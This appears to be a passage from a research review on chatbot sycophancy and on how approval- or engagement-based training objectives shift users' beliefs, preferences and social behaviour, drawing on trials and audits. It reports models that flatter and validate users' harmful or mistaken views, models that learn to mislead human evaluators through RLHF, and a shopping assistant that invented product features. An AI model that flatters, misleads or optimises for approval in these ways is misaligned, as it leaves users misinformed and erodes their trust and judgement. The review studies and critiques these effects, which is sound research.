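OpenAI accidentally ran a test of sorts on its real users. Over 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began returning all users to the previous version, which took about a day.

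According to OpenAI, the updated model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act impulsively and reinforced negative emotions. In its first statement, which *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* reproduces in part, the company called the replies "overly supportive but disingenuous".

The update added a new score to ChatGPT's training, computed from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also gave the model more recent data and changed how it used its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the thumbs data had probably amplified the shift. Memory seemed to make sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally.

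This is the best-documented case of a deployed chatbot becoming more sycophantic after its developer gave users' approval more weight. But OpenAI changed several things at once and published neither the weights nor any measurement of each change's effect. Outsiders have only the company's explanation, written within days of the withdrawal. That explanation fits what Williams and colleagues found with simulated users. A firmer test would have compared the same update with and without the thumbs score.

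OpenAI also said that the update had looked good in offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, and that the small number of users who tried it before the full release had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead because of the positive signals from users.

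Those signals came from thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. So users' approval affected the model twice, first as a training score and then as a test for release, and the second use was unlikely to catch a fault that the first had caused. This is an example of the selection among finished chatbots described in section 2, though a mild one, since OpenAI doesn't say that it chose versions by whether users came back weeks later. The company has since promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block launches over behaviour problems even when the user figures look good.

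### How often chatbots take the user's side

OpenAI withdrew the April update, which was unusually sycophantic, but models that were not withdrawn also tend to side with the user. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 models endorsed something a user had done or was considering. The study used three sets of material, and GPT-4o classified most of the replies as endorsing the action, not endorsing it, or taking no clear position.

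| Material | How often people endorsed the action | How often the models did |
|---|---|---|
| 3,027 requests for personal advice | 39% | "48% higher" on average |
| 2,000 posts from Reddit's r/AmITheAsshole forum in which the community judged the poster to be in the wrong | 0% | 51% |
| 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as lying or forging a signature | No figure | 47% |

The paper's headline figure, that AI endorsed users' actions "49% more often than humans", is probably a gap in percentage points, not a relative difference. The human baseline on the advice questions is 39%, so a relative difference of 48% would put the models at about 58%, and a gap of 48 points would put them at about 87%. The paper's chart labels each model with its "difference from the 39% human baseline", and labels the Reddit results the same way against a baseline of 0%, from which a relative increase can't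 be calculated. The three figures of 48, 51 and 47 average 48.7, which rounds to 49. If the headline figure is that average, it combines one ordinary comparison with people, one in which people score zero by design, and one with no human figure.

The 87% rate would also cover only a minority of replies, because it excludes every reply that took no clear position. For the typical model, that left replies to 885 of the 3,027 advice questions and 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful statements. Cheng and colleagues counted the excluded replies in several different ways and still found that the models endorsed users far more often than people did, so the direction of the result seems reliable.

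The Reddit figure is harder to interpret. Cheng and colleagues chose only posts where the community had condemned the poster, and had each model give a bare verdict of guilty or not. A model guessing at random would have sided with the poster in 50% of cases. The 51% shows that the models often disagreed with a strong human consensus, but it isn't enough to distinguish flattery from poor judgement. Adding posts where the community had backed the poster would have helped, because a flattering model would get nearly all of those right and a model guessing at random only half.

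An audit of finished models also can't show why they side with users. Williams and colleagues note that researchers don't know how much sycophancy comes from training on feedback and how much comes from the text a model first learned from. The large gap between models and people is what one would expect if approval had shaped the models, but it doesn't prove that it did.

The same audit might also give quite different rates today. In the preprint of the study, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that they tested the models between March and August 2025. The models included GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and seven models with publicly available weights from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen. Developers have since released newer models, and OpenAI has promised to test for sycophancy before each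 release.

### What one agreeable conversation does

Cheng and colleagues then tested the second link, the effect of the chatbot's behaviour on the user, in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from Reddit in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised the poster's behaviour. The first experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like. In the second, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply.

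In the third experiment, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The chatbot, GPT-4o with hidden instructions, treated the actions of half the participants as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and those of the other half as the opposite. The agreeable version endorsed users about as often as commercial chatbots do.

Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they had been in the right. They also rated their willingness to repair the relationship by apologising, working to improve the situation or changing something about themselves. The table shows the difference in ratings between those who got the agreeable chatbot or reply and those who got the critical one.

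| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
| Imagined quarrel, reply said to come from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
| Live chat about a real quarrel | 800 | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

These percentages are relative to the group with the critical reply. For the live chat, they imply that on a seven-point scale, average belief in being right was about 5.2 with the agreeable chatbot and 4.2 with the critical one, while average willingness to repair was about 4.4 with the agreeable chatbot and 4.9 with the critical one. The effects were smaller than for imagined quarrels, perhaps because people have firmer views about their own lives. But even the half-point difference in willingness to repair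 is noticeable after one short conversation.

Cheng and colleagues also asked participants in the imagined quarrels to write to the other person. In an exploratory analysis, 75% of participants apologised or admitted fault after a critical chatbot reply, compared with 50% after an agreeable one. Writing a message is closer to real behaviour than giving a rating, though the recipient was imaginary. The agreeable replies also mentioned the other person less often and rarely asked the user to consider that person's point of view. That could explain the result, but the experiments didn't test it separately.

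Cheng and colleagues compared the agreeable chatbot with a critical one that told people they had behaved badly. They included no neutral condition because participants tended to take neutral replies as quiet approval. A one-point gap could therefore mean that the agreeable chatbot made people surer of themselves, that the critical one made them less sure, or both.

For the imagined quarrels, the critical reply agreed with the Reddit voters. In the live chats, nobody had judged the participants' conflicts, and the researchers had asked for ambiguous ones. The critical chatbot criticised people whatever their story, so some of those who became more willing to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a chatbot's verdict influences people, but weaker evidence that an agreeable chatbot leaves them worse off than having no chatbot.

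This is an induced shift in the sense used here, since people were randomly assigned to a system and the two groups ended up with different views. The shift concerns one quarrel, and the researchers measured it within minutes. They don't report whether anyone later apologised to a friend or still felt as sure after a week.

Participants' age, personality and experience with AI changed the effect little, so Cheng and colleagues concluded that almost anyone can be susceptible. The effect was stronger among those who thought the adviser was objective, and participants often described even the agreeable chatbot as "fair" or "honest". In the second experiment, people trusted a reply less when they believed an AI had written it, but the reply influenced their judgement of the quarrel just as much.

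Participants also rated the quality of the agreeable replies 9 to 15% higher and had more trust in the system's competence and morality. In the first and third experiments, their stated likelihood of using it again for similar questions was 13% higher. The researchers recorded only these intentions, not whether participants actually came back.

Training a chatbot on those quality ratings would push it towards the replies that made people less willing to apologise. People might have rated these replies highly because they enjoy hearing that they are right, in which case their reluctance to apologise would be a side effect. But participants gave their ratings after the conversation, so the replies may have raised the ratings by persuading people that they were in the right, and therefore that the chatbot was a good judge. The experiments can't separate these two explanations.

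### Ratings from real conversations

Paid participants in an experiment may rate chatbots differently from ordinary users. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied users' ratings of their own conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of the four authors work. They looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning a risk that the user will come away with false beliefs, with value judgements that aren't really their own, or having acted against their own values.

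They defined a separate scale for each of these risks, from none through mild and moderate to severe. On the beliefs scale, failing to correct a wrong statistic is mild, validating a questionable belief is moderate, and confirming a delusion about a government plot is severe. On the values scale, a severe case is a user who trusts only the AI's moral judgement. On the actions scale, a severe case is a user who hands decisions in many areas of life to the AI.

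No person read most of these conversations. A smaller model first removed those with no bearing on the question, such as purely technical work, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest. On a test set, more than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's. This is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because an error of one level can turn a mild case into a moderate one. Sharma and colleagues say their figures are not precise estimates.

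The main sample was 1.5 million conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025, about 60% of them with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The most common kind of severe case, a severe risk to the user's beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot that held 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases a day. Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those on health or on society and culture, and less than 1% of those on software, which was by far the most common subject.

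Where users' beliefs were at risk, the most common cause was sycophantic validation, and the chatbot rarely made things up outright. Typically a user looked for confirmation, the chatbot gave it, and the user built on it. In 0.048% of conversations, there were also signs that this had affected the user, such as the user acting on a false belief. This is probably an undercount, since people who regret acting on a chatbot's advice may never go back to tell it.

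Sharma and colleagues also examined a second sample of more than 500,000 conversations, from late 2024 to late 2025, in which users had pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds of risk, moderate and severe cases had a higher share of thumbs-up than rated conversations overall. The share was also higher than usual when users showed signs of having adopted a false belief. It was far lower when users showed signs of having acted or judged against their own values, and many of those users expressed regret in the conversation. So the ratings seem to reflect harm that users have noticed but not harm that they haven't.

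In the same sample, moderate and severe cases became more common over the year, especially from about June 2025. Sharma and colleagues couldn't identify the cause. The rise followed the release of the Claude 4 models, but it was gradual, and the kind of people who leave ratings may also have changed.

A preference model trained on ratings like these could learn to score validation higher than a useful challenge, though the analysis doesn't show that any developer has trained one this way. The analysis also compares different conversations, while training compares different replies to the same request. Suppose people who talk to a chatbot about a personal crisis are grateful and press thumbs-up 85% of the time, whatever it replies, while everyone else does so 75% of the time. A preference model that learned this would give the same bonus to every reply in a personal crisis, and the bonus would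 cancel out when training compared those replies. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how users would have rated a different reply. The live-chat experiment by Cheng and colleagues partly addresses this problem, because it assigned people to chatbots at random and they rated the agreeable one higher.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model. They prepared 360 conversations designed to elicit disempowering replies from a chatbot, such as one in which a user asks it to decide a moral question. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each. A preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers then picked the best reply from larger and larger groups, which imitates training that optimises increasingly hard for the model's score. If the preference model had favoured disempowering replies, they would have become more common as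 the groups grew.

The share of disempowering replies hardly changed. This preference model did not reward disempowerment as strongly as users' thumbs ratings would suggest, but it did not discourage it either. The model that judged which replies were disempowering was inconsistent, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed. The preference model was trained for honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, and one trained only on users' thumbs ratings might behave quite differently.

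## How can a change in users be traced to the objective?

Cheng and colleagues used hidden instructions to make their chatbot agreeable, so their experiments show how an agreeable chatbot affects people, but not that any training objective caused those effects. To attribute a change in users to an objective, a researcher has to show that users changed, that the system caused the change, and that a system with a different objective would have changed them less or differently, using a separate comparison for each claim.

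| Claim | Comparison | What else could explain the result |
|---|---|---|
| Users changed | The same people before and after | They were already like this when they arrived |
| The system caused it | People assigned at random to have the system or not | Age, the season, the news, or anything else that happened meanwhile |
| The objective was responsible | People assigned at random to systems with different objectives | Any system of this kind would have done the same |

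Suppose, with invented numbers, that people average 50 on a loneliness scale when they sign up for a chatbot and 56 a month later. Similar people without a chatbot go from 50 to 53, and similar people with a chatbot trained on another objective go from 50 to 55. The six points then divide up as follows:

$$\underbrace{56-50}_{6} = \underbrace{53-50}_{3\ \text{would have happened anyway}} + \underbrace{55-53}_{2\ \text{exposure}} + \underbrace{56-55}_{1\ \text{objective}}$$

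The exposure effect is the change caused by using the comparison chatbot, and the objective effect is the further change caused by the objective being studied. The size of each effect depends on which chatbot the researchers chose for comparison, since every chatbot has some objective. If users of the comparison chatbot had ended at 53, like people without a chatbot, the exposure effect would be zero and the objective effect would be three points.

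Watching users over time shows how much they changed in total, but not how much of that change came from the objective. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) gives the example of a user who grows more isolated while using an assistant. The assistant may have contributed to the isolation, the user may have turned to the assistant because of their isolation, or both.

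### What goes wrong in practice

People who drop out of a study may differ from those who stay. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to chatbots that play characters, and reached only 439 of them (37%) again about a year later. If the users who had become loneliest were also the least likely to answer the second survey, those who answered would look less lonely than users as a whole. The researchers applied a Heckman correction, which models who comes back and adjusts the results, but its accuracy depends on assumptions about why people left. They also had not assigned anyone to use the app, so even if everyone had responded, the study could not have shown whether the app caused any changes in its users.

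Drop-out can also bias a randomised trial if more people leave one group than another. In two of the four experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), people were more likely to leave if they were talking to a human persuader than to an AI. The researchers used Lee bounds to check how much this could have affected the results. If 96% of one group finish and 92% of the other, the method removes the highest-scoring 4.2% of finishers from the first group and recalculates the difference, then does the same with the lowest-scoring 4.2% instead. The true effect among people who would have finished in either group should lie between the two results. The AI's advantage was above zero at both bounds.

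Questionnaires record what people notice about themselves and are willing to admit. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, add that people who know researchers are logging their conversations may talk to a chatbot differently from people using one for their own purposes. One answer is to measure behaviour that takes participants a little time or effort. At the end of a four-week trial, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, let people spend extra time saying goodbye to their chatbot, and 44% did. Those who said goodbye had also reported much more sadness at the end of conversations (65.6 on a 100-point scale, against 35.9 for the others), so in this case behaviour and self-report agreed.

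The amount of use is harder to handle. Outside a trial, people decide how long they talk, and a lonely person may well talk longer. Most trials fix the schedule, which makes the groups comparable but also removes one way an objective could affect people. A chatbot trained for engagement might do most of its harm by taking up someone's evenings, and a trial that gives everybody fifteen minutes a day can't detect that.

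Trials also tend to be short, so an effect measured on the last day may fade within a week, and a slower one may not have appeared yet. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared people using a companion chatbot with a control group for three weeks, then sent another survey four weeks after the trial ended. Of the 155 people who had finished the trial, 130 answered it.

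### Three chatbots and no empty arm

In a Google DeepMind study, *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot given information about its users affects them differently from one without it. They randomly assigned 992 participants to three arms. Each participant talked to a chatbot about their relationships once a day for five days, for 15 to 20 minutes each time. In the control arm, the chatbot kept nothing from one day to the next. In the memory arm, it received a summary of the person's earlier conversations. In the survey arm, it received a description of the person based on a long questionnaire about their personality, life events and hobbies.

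After each session, participants rated how close they felt to the chatbot, how competent and useful it seemed, how personal the conversation had been and how willing they were to take its advice. Before and after the week, they also rated how comfortable they would be asking a chatbot, an acquaintance, a friend or an expert for advice, and how acceptable it is to use chatbots for advice, care or friendship. The researchers also counted pieces of personal information in the conversation logs.

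Closeness rose by 0.15 points a session in the control arm, 0.18 in the memory arm and 0.13 in the survey arm, or about 0.6, 0.72 and 0.52 points between the first session and the fifth. Averaged over the five sessions, closeness was 4.16 in the control arm, 4.18 with memory and 4.22 with the survey. Chance could easily produce differences this small between the arms.

People in the control arm grew no less close to their chatbot than people in the other two arms, so the closeness probably came from something all three arms shared rather than from the chatbot's knowledge of them. The obvious candidate is talking to a chatbot every day. Perceived competence and usefulness followed the same pattern, rising by 0.14 points a session whichever chatbot people had.

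Besides being exposed repeatedly, people in every arm answered the same questions five times and moved to a new topic each day. Akbulut and colleagues analysed only people who finished, which excluded 108 of the 1,107 who completed the first session. If people who never warmed to the chatbot were more likely to quit, the average rise is too high. Drop-out did not differ significantly between the arms, so it matters less for comparisons between them.

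The finding of no difference between the arms is also uncertain. The standard error on the extra rise in the memory arm is 0.03 points a session, so the true figure could plausibly be as high as 0.09. Over the week, that would be about 0.35 points, more than half the rise in the control arm. The trial shows that people grow closer to a chatbot without memory, but it does not rule out that memory adds to the effect.

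Some outcomes differed between the arms, which points to personalisation. The number of personal details people disclosed rose by 0.25 a session in the memory arm, compared with 0.16 in the control arm. People's own ratings of how personal the conversations were did not differ in this way, so a study that relied on questionnaires would have missed the effect. The finding is tentative because Akbulut and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance, and the gap in average disclosure, 3.34 details against 3.04, fell just short of significance after correction for multiple tests.

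A difference between arms of an experiment can come from anything that differed between them, including things the researchers didn't intend to test. In Akbulut and colleagues' study, people in both personalised arms were less ready to take the chatbot's advice after the first session than people in the control arm, by 0.34 points with memory and 0.39 with the survey. The memory chatbot had nothing to remember on the first day, but it already had instructions on how to personalise its replies, which the control chatbot lacked. The researchers accept that the wording of these instructions may explain the gap.

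Everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot, so there is no comparison group without AI. This matters a great deal for measuring changes outside the conversation, though hardly at all for closeness, since nobody can rate their closeness to a chatbot they haven't met. After five days, participants found it more acceptable to share intimate information with an AI, by 0.74 points, and to seek friendship from one, by 0.47. A week of thinking about relationships, or of answering questions about chatbots, might have changed these answers even without a chatbot.

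Akbulut and colleagues also report that people in the control and memory arms became less comfortable asking other people for advice. But their statistics compare comfort with human advisers to comfort with chatbots after the study, adjusting for each person's earlier ratings, and would look much the same if people had simply become more comfortable with chatbots. To find out whether chatbots discourage people from asking their friends for advice, researchers need a group that doesn't use a chatbot during the week of the study, as in the three-week trial behind *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026).

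### Trials that vary the training

The personalised chatbots in *Tailored to you* differed from the control only in the text they received alongside the conversation. Akbulut and colleagues warn that changing the training could produce quite different behaviour. Most chatbot trials likewise vary the instructions, the topic or the memory rather than the training, and so test how system behaviour affects users.

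Kirk and colleagues used a steering vector, a learned pattern added to a model's internal signals, to make the model seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly, on a scale from −1 to +1. This controls the behaviour precisely but doesn't show which objective would produce it. To connect their trial with real products, they scored 100 existing models on the same behaviour and found that the median model released in 2025 matched a setting of 0.28. The trial therefore covers a realistic level of relationship-seeking, though training on approval is only one possible reason why commercial models reach that level.

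Kirk and colleagues also recruited a separate group who had one conversation with the chatbot and answered questions a month later. People who talked to the chatbot for a month were about twice as likely as this group to say goodbye to it. The researchers did not assign people to the two groups at random, so they decline to conclude that longer exposure caused the difference.

A few studies change the objective and then measure people. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), the study by Wen and colleagues mentioned in section 3, compared how accurately people judged whether a model's answers were correct before and after the model was trained for approval. On reading questions, people's error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5% with one preference model and from 40.8% to 48.2% with another. On programming tasks, it rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. Models trained on a more accurate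 reward misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was responsible, rather than training in general.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared two objectives in *RLHS* by training small language models as shopping assistants on ratings from simulated customers. One objective used ratings given straight after the conversation, and the other used ratings given after the customer had seen how the purchase turned out. With immediate ratings, customers' satisfaction rose during training while the value they got from their purchases fell below zero, partly because the assistant claimed products had features they lacked. With delayed ratings, satisfaction and value rose together. In a further test, real people also got better value from the assistant trained on delayed ratings and were more satisfied with it.

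Both studies trace the objective's effect on people, but they measure a judgement or a purchase, so they can't show whether anyone wanted different things afterwards. In *PRISM-X* (2026), 530 people compared models that differed in how their developers had tuned them to users' preferences, but the researchers asked which model people preferred, not how the models affected them.

The longest test of training objectives on real chatbot users comes from a company trying to retain its users. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) worked on the Chai app, where chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters. They trained three small preference models on users' behaviour. One predicted whether the user would keep talking, one whether the user would accept a reply without asking for a new one, and one whether both would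 happen. The chatbot wrote four replies to each message and sent the one that the preference model scored highest. For thirty days, new users got either one of these three versions or the same chatbot with no preference model.

| What the preference model predicted | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user accepts the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
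| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

All the figures are relative to the chatbot with no preference model. Every row used the same underlying chatbot, so exposure to a chatbot can't explain the differences between them. The objective aimed at longer conversations produced the longest ones but brought back the fewest users. The retention figures have margins of about 4.5 points either way, so the gap between 24.7% and 30.3% could be due to chance.

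This is an effect of the objective on what people did over a month, but the company measured only use of the app, which can rise whether the replies suit users' existing tastes or change them. Irvine and colleagues also applied the objective by choosing among finished replies, without retraining the chatbot, so the experiment may understate the effect of full training. Researchers have made similar comparisons on social media feeds by changing what the ranking favours.

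### Predicting the shift before release

An experiment finds a harmful influence by exposing people to it. A company could avoid that exposure if it could predict how a new feed would change its users, which requires a model of how preferences change. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) describes two ways to get one. Researchers can borrow a model from existing work on how opinions form, as Kasirzadeh and Evans did with polarisation, or learn one from data.

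Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, a paper that preceded the one about Bob, take the second route. They describe a user's preferences at a given moment as a list of numbers $u$, and each item as a list of numbers $x$. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, written $x \cdot u$, gives how much the user would engage with the item. They then assume a rule for how users choose from the items on screen:

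$$P(\text{user picks } x) \propto p(x)\, e^{\beta\, x \cdot u}$$

Here $p(x)$ is how common that kind of item is on the screen, and β is how reliably the person picks what they like best. When β = 0, preferences don't affect the choice.

A company's records show users' choices but not their preferences, so a neural network estimates a user's preferences at the next step from their history and converts the estimate into a predicted choice with the formula above. Training adjusts the network until its predictions match what users chose. To test a new feed, the researchers start with a user's history. The feed selects the next items, the network predicts the user's choice, and the researchers add that choice to the history and repeat the process. Many such runs give a forecast of how the user's preferences would change.

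The forecast then needs a baseline. Carroll and colleagues score each shift by how much better the chosen items look to the changed user than to the same user under a "safe" alternative:

$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t \cdot u_t^{\text{feed}} - x_t \cdot u_t^{\text{safe}}\right]$$

The gap is about zero for a feed that shows people things they would have enjoyed anyway. In Bob's case it would be 200 points per showing, because the influenced Bob rates the conspiracy content +100 and the natural Bob rates it −100.

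Carroll and colleagues consider two candidates for the safe alternative. The first is to use the user's initial preferences, which they call very crude because people's tastes change anyway. The second is the natural shift, which is how the user's preferences would change under a recommender that picks items at random.

The researchers tested the method on simulated users because only simulation let them check the estimated preferences against the true ones. They made users with certain preferences choose more predictably, which creates an incentive for a feed to shift users toward those preferences. One feed maximised engagement at the next step, another maximised it over the long run, and a third was also rewarded for showing items that users would have liked under each of the two baselines.

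| Feed | Engagement by current preferences | By initial preferences | By naturally shifted preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next step only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long run, with baseline scores added | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run feed earned the most engagement by showing people items that they would not have liked without its influence. Its gap from the natural shift was 8.58, compared with 3.70 for the next-step feed and 0.71 for the feed with the baseline scores. The feed with the baseline scores earned 30% less engagement than the long-run feed. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but a company that depends on engagement might disagree.

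These figures use the simulation's true rules. The trained network estimated the gap for the long-run feed at about 3.5 instead of 8.58. It still ranked that feed as worse than the one with the baseline scores, so it could help a company choose between two feeds. But a company that released any feed whose estimated gap fell below a fixed limit could approve one that moves people more than twice as far as predicted.

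The method simulates every step from objective to user in one computation, with a neural network in place of the user. Real users may change in ways the network never learned, especially if its training records come from only one or two earlier feeds. The researchers can check its predicted choices against real ones, but they can't check its predicted preferences. For example, Kasirzadeh and Evans describe two students who click on the same articles for different reasons. Their records would look identical until the feed offered them something new.

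The natural shift also assumes that a random feed is close to no feed at all. Carroll and colleagues would ideally know how people would change if they could see and weigh everything available. A random feed instead shows people a sample of what the platform has. If seven in ten videos are angry, perhaps because an earlier feed rewarded anger, about seven in ten of the random picks will be too, and any resulting taste for anger will be treated as natural. On the other hand, if someone discovers jazz through recommendations, that change counts as a departure from the baseline. Carroll and colleagues accept such false alarms to be cautious, and treat a large gap from the baseline as a reason to investigate.

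## What changes in users over weeks of talking to chatbots?

Cheng and colleagues measured people's opinions within minutes of a single conversation, but people who ask a chatbot for advice tend to come back to it. An effect that appears after one chat could fade or grow with repeated use, and other effects might take weeks to appear. In several trials published between March 2025 and August 2026, people talked to a chatbot regularly for three or four weeks.

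None of these trials varied a training objective, so their results are evidence about the effects of objectives only if there is separate reason to think an objective would produce the chatbot's behaviour.

### Three weeks with an agreeable adviser

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues report five studies involving 3,075 people in the United States. They preregistered the studies, publishing their hypotheses and planned analyses before they collected the data. All the chatbots ran on GPT-4o, with different instructions.

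Ibrahim and colleagues compared the sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one, which Cheng and colleagues had not done. GPT-4o tends to side with users even when not told to. To make it neutral, the researchers had it write a reply with no guidance on whose side to take, and a second pass then removed any validating language. A commercial chatbot with default settings would probably fall between the two versions, so the gap between them may overstate the effect of ordinary products.

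Three of the studies looked at single conversations. In the first, people said they wanted understanding and recognition much more from someone close to them than from an AI, but wanted practical advice about equally from both. In the second, people who discussed a personal problem with the sycophantic chatbot felt that it gave them more understanding and recognition than the neutral one, but no better information. In the third, 592 people discussed a problem with one of the two chatbots and then predicted how a conversation about it with a particular friend, partner or relative would go. Those who had used the sycophantic chatbot expected to have to work harder to make that person understand (d = 0.18) and felt more strongly that they had already talked the matter through enough (d = 0.26).

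The effect size d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary. At d = 0.2, a random person from the higher-scoring group would score higher than a random person from the other group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups were the same.

The fourth study lasted three weeks. Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 adults, who resembled the US population in age, gender and ethnicity, to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no chatbot. People with a chatbot had four conversations a week, each at least seven turns long. They chose their topics from 16 prompts about someone who had done or was considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers wanted topics where agreement could do harm, so the effects may be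 larger than they would be for someone who mostly asks for recipes. The chatbots had no memory of earlier conversations.

| Measure | Sycophantic compared with neutral chatbot | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|
| How far people favoured close others over their chatbot for advice | 0.37 points less, on a 7-point scale | 0.19 |
| Satisfaction with real-world social contact | 5.51 against 5.70, on a 7-point scale | 0.20 |
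| How much more understood people felt by others than by their chatbot | 0.13 points against 0.56 | 0.25 |
| Time spent with other people | No significant difference | −0.03 |
| Feeling understood by other people | No significant difference | −0.08 |
| Intellectual humility | No significant difference | 0.01 |

The difference in the first row appeared early and held for all three weeks, so it looks more like a quick response to the chatbot's manner than a slow drift. It is also unclear how much of it reflects a change in the person. The weekly question was about the participant's own chatbot, and people may prefer consulting a pleasant chatbot to a neutral one without thinking differently of their friends.

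That explanation doesn't work for social satisfaction, which concerns people's contact with each other. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the chatbot raised the standard by which people judged their friends and family. In their analysis, the narrower gap between feeling understood by people and feeling understood by the chatbot accounted for 41% of the fall in satisfaction. This is only suggestive, because they randomized which chatbot people used, not how understood people felt. They also tested another explanation, that people who complain about someone to an agreeable chatbot think worse of that person afterward. In a separate study of 1,099 people, those who had one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more than those who used the neutral one, and were no less able to take that person's point of view.

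That null result also suggests that criticism, more than agreement, may have produced much of the gap Cheng and colleagues found between their two chatbots. But the two teams asked different questions, so the comparison is rough.

The group without a chatbot filled in only the first and last surveys, while Ibrahim and colleagues measured advice-seeking and social satisfaction in the weekly ones. For those two outcomes, the trial therefore compares only one chatbot with another. It can't show whether people with the neutral chatbot also became less satisfied with their friends, or more satisfied.

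In the fifth study, 500 people each had a short conversation with unlabeled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, in random order, and then picked the one they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected from an even split. People who chose it more often said that it understood them best than that it gave objective advice, which was the typical reason for choosing the challenging one.

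These choices resemble the data that developers collect when they ask people to compare answers. A company that trained on such choices would move its chatbot towards the version that, in the three-week study, left people slightly less satisfied with their social lives. This argument combines results from two different groups of people, and people chose after only three turns with each chatbot. It still gives a reason to connect an approval objective with an effect that lasts longer than one conversation. Letting users pick a chatbot's personality would also not remove the problem, since most of them would pick that version.

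### A month of ChatGPT

The largest shift in stated preferences comes from a trial in which the researchers didn't try to make the chatbot sycophantic. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) describes a 28-day experiment by MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. Participants talked to ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to one of three kinds of topic. Some received a daily personal prompt, such as reflecting on what they were grateful for. Others received an impersonal one, such as how historical events shaped technology, and the rest talked about whatever they liked.

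*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used the same trial to study preferences. On the first and last days, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues. They could tick a chatbot, a human or both, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Topic of the daily conversations | Chose AI, before and after | Change | Chose a human, before and after | Change |
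|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | +11.6 | 82.6% → 72.3% | −10.3 |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | +9.5 | 80.5% → 75.1% | −5.4 |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | −1.2 | 83.1% → 81.6% | −1.5 |
| Everyone | 25.4% → 31.9% | +6.5 | 82.1% → 76.5% | −5.6 |

Members of the non-personal group also used ChatGPT every day and answered the same survey twice, but their preferences hardly moved, so daily use alone doesn't explain the shift. The share choosing AI rose by 12.8 percentage points more in the personal group than in the non-personal one. *Tailored to you* could not have separated the effect of personal conversation from that of daily use, because everyone in that trial talked about relationships.

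The open-ended group's conversations were closest to ordinary use. Only 9.6% of them were about emotional support, compared with 43.1% in the personal group, yet the open-ended group's preference for AI rose nearly as much. Perhaps a few personal conversations are enough to cause this, or perhaps people who choose their own topics come to trust the chatbot for other reasons.

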